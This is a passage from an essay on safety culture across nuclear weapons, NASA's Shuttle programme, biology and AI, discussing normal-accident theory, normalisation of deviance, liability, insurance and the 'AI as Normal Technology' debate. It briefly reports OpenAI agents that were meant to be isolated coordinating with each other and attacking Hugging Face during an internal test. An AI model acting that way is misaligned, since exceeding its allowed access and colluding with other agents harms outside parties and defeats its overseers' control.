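| Serious accidents | Good organisation can prevent them | Inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems |
| Safety as a goal | Comes first | Competes with other goals |
| Backup parts | Make a system more reliable | Often cause accidents by adding complexity and encouraging risks |
| Learning from accidents | Works, with help from simulations | Denial and bad reporting get in the way |

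Sagan found that the American organisations in charge of nuclear weapons fitted the pessimistic column, but he did not consider them incompetent. He wrote that they performed "with more success than we should have reasonably expected" (quoted in Milan 2016, *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*). His conference paper *Limits of safety* adds that people inside such organisations have narrow interests, which limit what they learn from near-accidents. In 1974, for example, some of Sandia's managers objected that recalling bombs would make the laboratory look imperfect.

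*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) criticises both sides. It agrees with Perrow that backups can cause accidents. The loose metal that blocked the coolant in the Detroit reactor in 1966 was an extra safety feature. But the paper points out that engineers can also make a system simpler or remove the hazard. The biologists did this by switching to bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and Google did it by adopting a programming language that prevents buffer overflows.

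Dulac and colleagues also doubt that the high-reliability organisations had to manage the hardest kind of system. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart, so there is time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather. These organisations also understand their equipment almost completely, and safety is close to being their main purpose.

This helps explain why NASA managed the Space Shuttle's software so much better than its insulating foam. The programmers knew exactly what their code had to do, but nobody fully understood why foam came off, and NASA could not wait for complete knowledge before every launch. At any time it had more than 3,000 waivers in force, which allowed the Shuttle to fly with unresolved problems. Before the *Columbia* accident, NASA also gave Shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down to an important launch for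 the International Space Station, so they could see which goal mattered most, whatever managers said about safety.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known account of how people come to accept such problems. She argued that the managers and engineers had not knowingly broken the rules. When they first found damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets, they analysed it and decided it was acceptable. Each safe return seemed to confirm their decision, so when they found worse damage, they judged it by the new standard. Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance".

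*Challenger* broke up on the 25th Shuttle flight. If each flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been 0.96²⁴, or 38%. So the 24 safe flights could not show that the seals were safe, although they were enough to reassure people.

Vaughan's account fits Slotin well, because he had done the same experiment many times without harm. It fits TEPCO badly, because the tsunami warning came from a new calculation, not from a fault the company had gradually got used to.

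Perrow explains why careful people have accidents, not why people neglect a danger they know about. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his verdict on Three Mile Island: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". He was right to defend the operators, but Dunn had foreseen the accident a year earlier, so OpenAI's agents are a better example of unexpected complexity. Those programs were supposedly isolated but still managed to work together. Even there, a separate login for each agent would have made the system less tightly coupled.

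### Liability, insurance, funders and regulators

Liability clearly made a difference to cash machines. American banks, which had to prove their case in a dispute, took more care than British ones. Mills notes that AI optimists, including President Trump, point to the threat of lawsuits or prosecution.

Liability works less well for very large disasters because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 billion, so it would refuse to pay $2 billion to remove the danger. The Price-Anderson Act had a similar effect because it limited nuclear owners' losses.

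Insurance can correct this or make it worse. If the company had to buy $500 billion of cover at a fair price, the premium would be about $5 billion. If the insurer would drop that charge once the danger was gone, the company would pay $2 billion to remove the danger. But if the insurer charged the same either way, the company would have even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance.

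*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) examines when the good effect outweighs the bad one. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not pay for the study. He expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than customers, because market pressure is weakest there. He wants governments to require the leading AI developers to buy cover for catastrophes from one specialised insurer, preferably one the developers own jointly. Insurers have sometimes failed because they ignored risks to undercut rivals, which a single insurer would not have to do.

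Among the cases, the best precedent for insuring AI is the nuclear operators' joint insurer, which uses inspection grades to set premiums. But nuclear inspectors can compare dozens of similar reactors and draw on decades of experience, while an AI insurer would have to guess the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

A single funder did the most for safety in recombinant DNA research, where few university biologists could work without NIH money. The American government now also uses its funding to make DNA orders safer, but about a quarter of customers do not depend on its money. A funder with different priorities can weaken safety, as when the Atomic Energy Commission moved money from safety research to a new type of reactor, and when the Pentagon put new weapons ahead of repairs to old ones. AI companies have many investors, none of whom has the NIH's power or its reasons to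 use it.

Independent regulators made the clearest difference in civil nuclear power, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed Peach Bottom after peer pressure had failed. Independence mattered as much as legal power. Japan's regulator, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear energy, did not make TEPCO prepare for the tsunami. The US Commerce Department's suspension of Fable 5 shows that a government can stop an AI release, but the department isn't a safety regulator.

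None of these four methods explains the atmospheric ignition calculation or the Berg letter. In both cases, a few scientists who understood the danger either made the decisions themselves or could directly warn the people who did. They would also have been among the victims. That kind of restraint is hard to reproduce in a company with thousands of employees and impatient shareholders.

### The case for learning by building

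The strongest opposing view accepts that young industries often neglect safety but denies that this calls for extraordinary measures. In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor list American industries where companies once competed by cutting corners, including clothing factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. Companies did this because other people bore the costs, and this competition ended once regulators made the companies bear them.

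Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that dangerous uses of AI spread slowly because unreliable products fail. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could not safely put an untested car on every road. Among American companies, Waymo had a reputation for caution and took the lead. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously poor, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these results, but four companies are a small sample, and they admit that Tesla's fate is still uncertain.

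A related argument is that people can learn how to make a technology safe only by building and using it. On this view, a large early safety budget is spent on imaginary dangers while the real ones remain unknown. Several of the cases support this. The biologists' fears about ordinary gene-splicing were mostly mistaken. The Atomic Energy Commission concentrated on breaks in large pipes, but small leaks and human error turned out to matter more. Microsoft's security process improved because engineers traced each new flaw to the mistake that had let it through.

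Kapoor and Narayanan develop the software example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to Derek Thompson. Automated tools that anyone could download have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders used the tools to repair their own systems, and governments did not need to ban them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early years of internet worms were painful and that government action might have reduced the harm.

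But the other cases show that experiments can often replace experience. One test on mice showed which nanotubes behaved like asbestos, and the Idaho tests exposed a weakness in emergency cooling without a real accident. Physicists settled the question of atmospheric ignition with calculations. In the clearest cases of neglect, people already had the knowledge they needed. The argument therefore supports building small versions and testing them, but it does not excuse ignoring the results.

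The attacks of 2026 also weaken one part of "AI as Normal Technology". Narayanan and Kapoor expect the risks to come mainly from the use of AI in products, which customers and regulators can slow down. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test inside the company, before any customer or regulator could intervene. "AI is not normal technology", a reply on LessWrong, argues more broadly that gradual early effects would not make AI like earlier technologies.

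Instead of restricting AI, Kapoor and Narayanan propose resilience, which means preparing society to withstand attacks and accidents wherever they come from. They want governments to help hospitals, schools and power companies find flaws in their systems, and to improve the screening of DNA orders. These proposals are sensible, and most would be useful even without AI. But they depend on governments doing unglamorous work before a disaster, which Kapoor and Narayanan concede the American government does badly. The slow progress of the DNA screening rules is an example.
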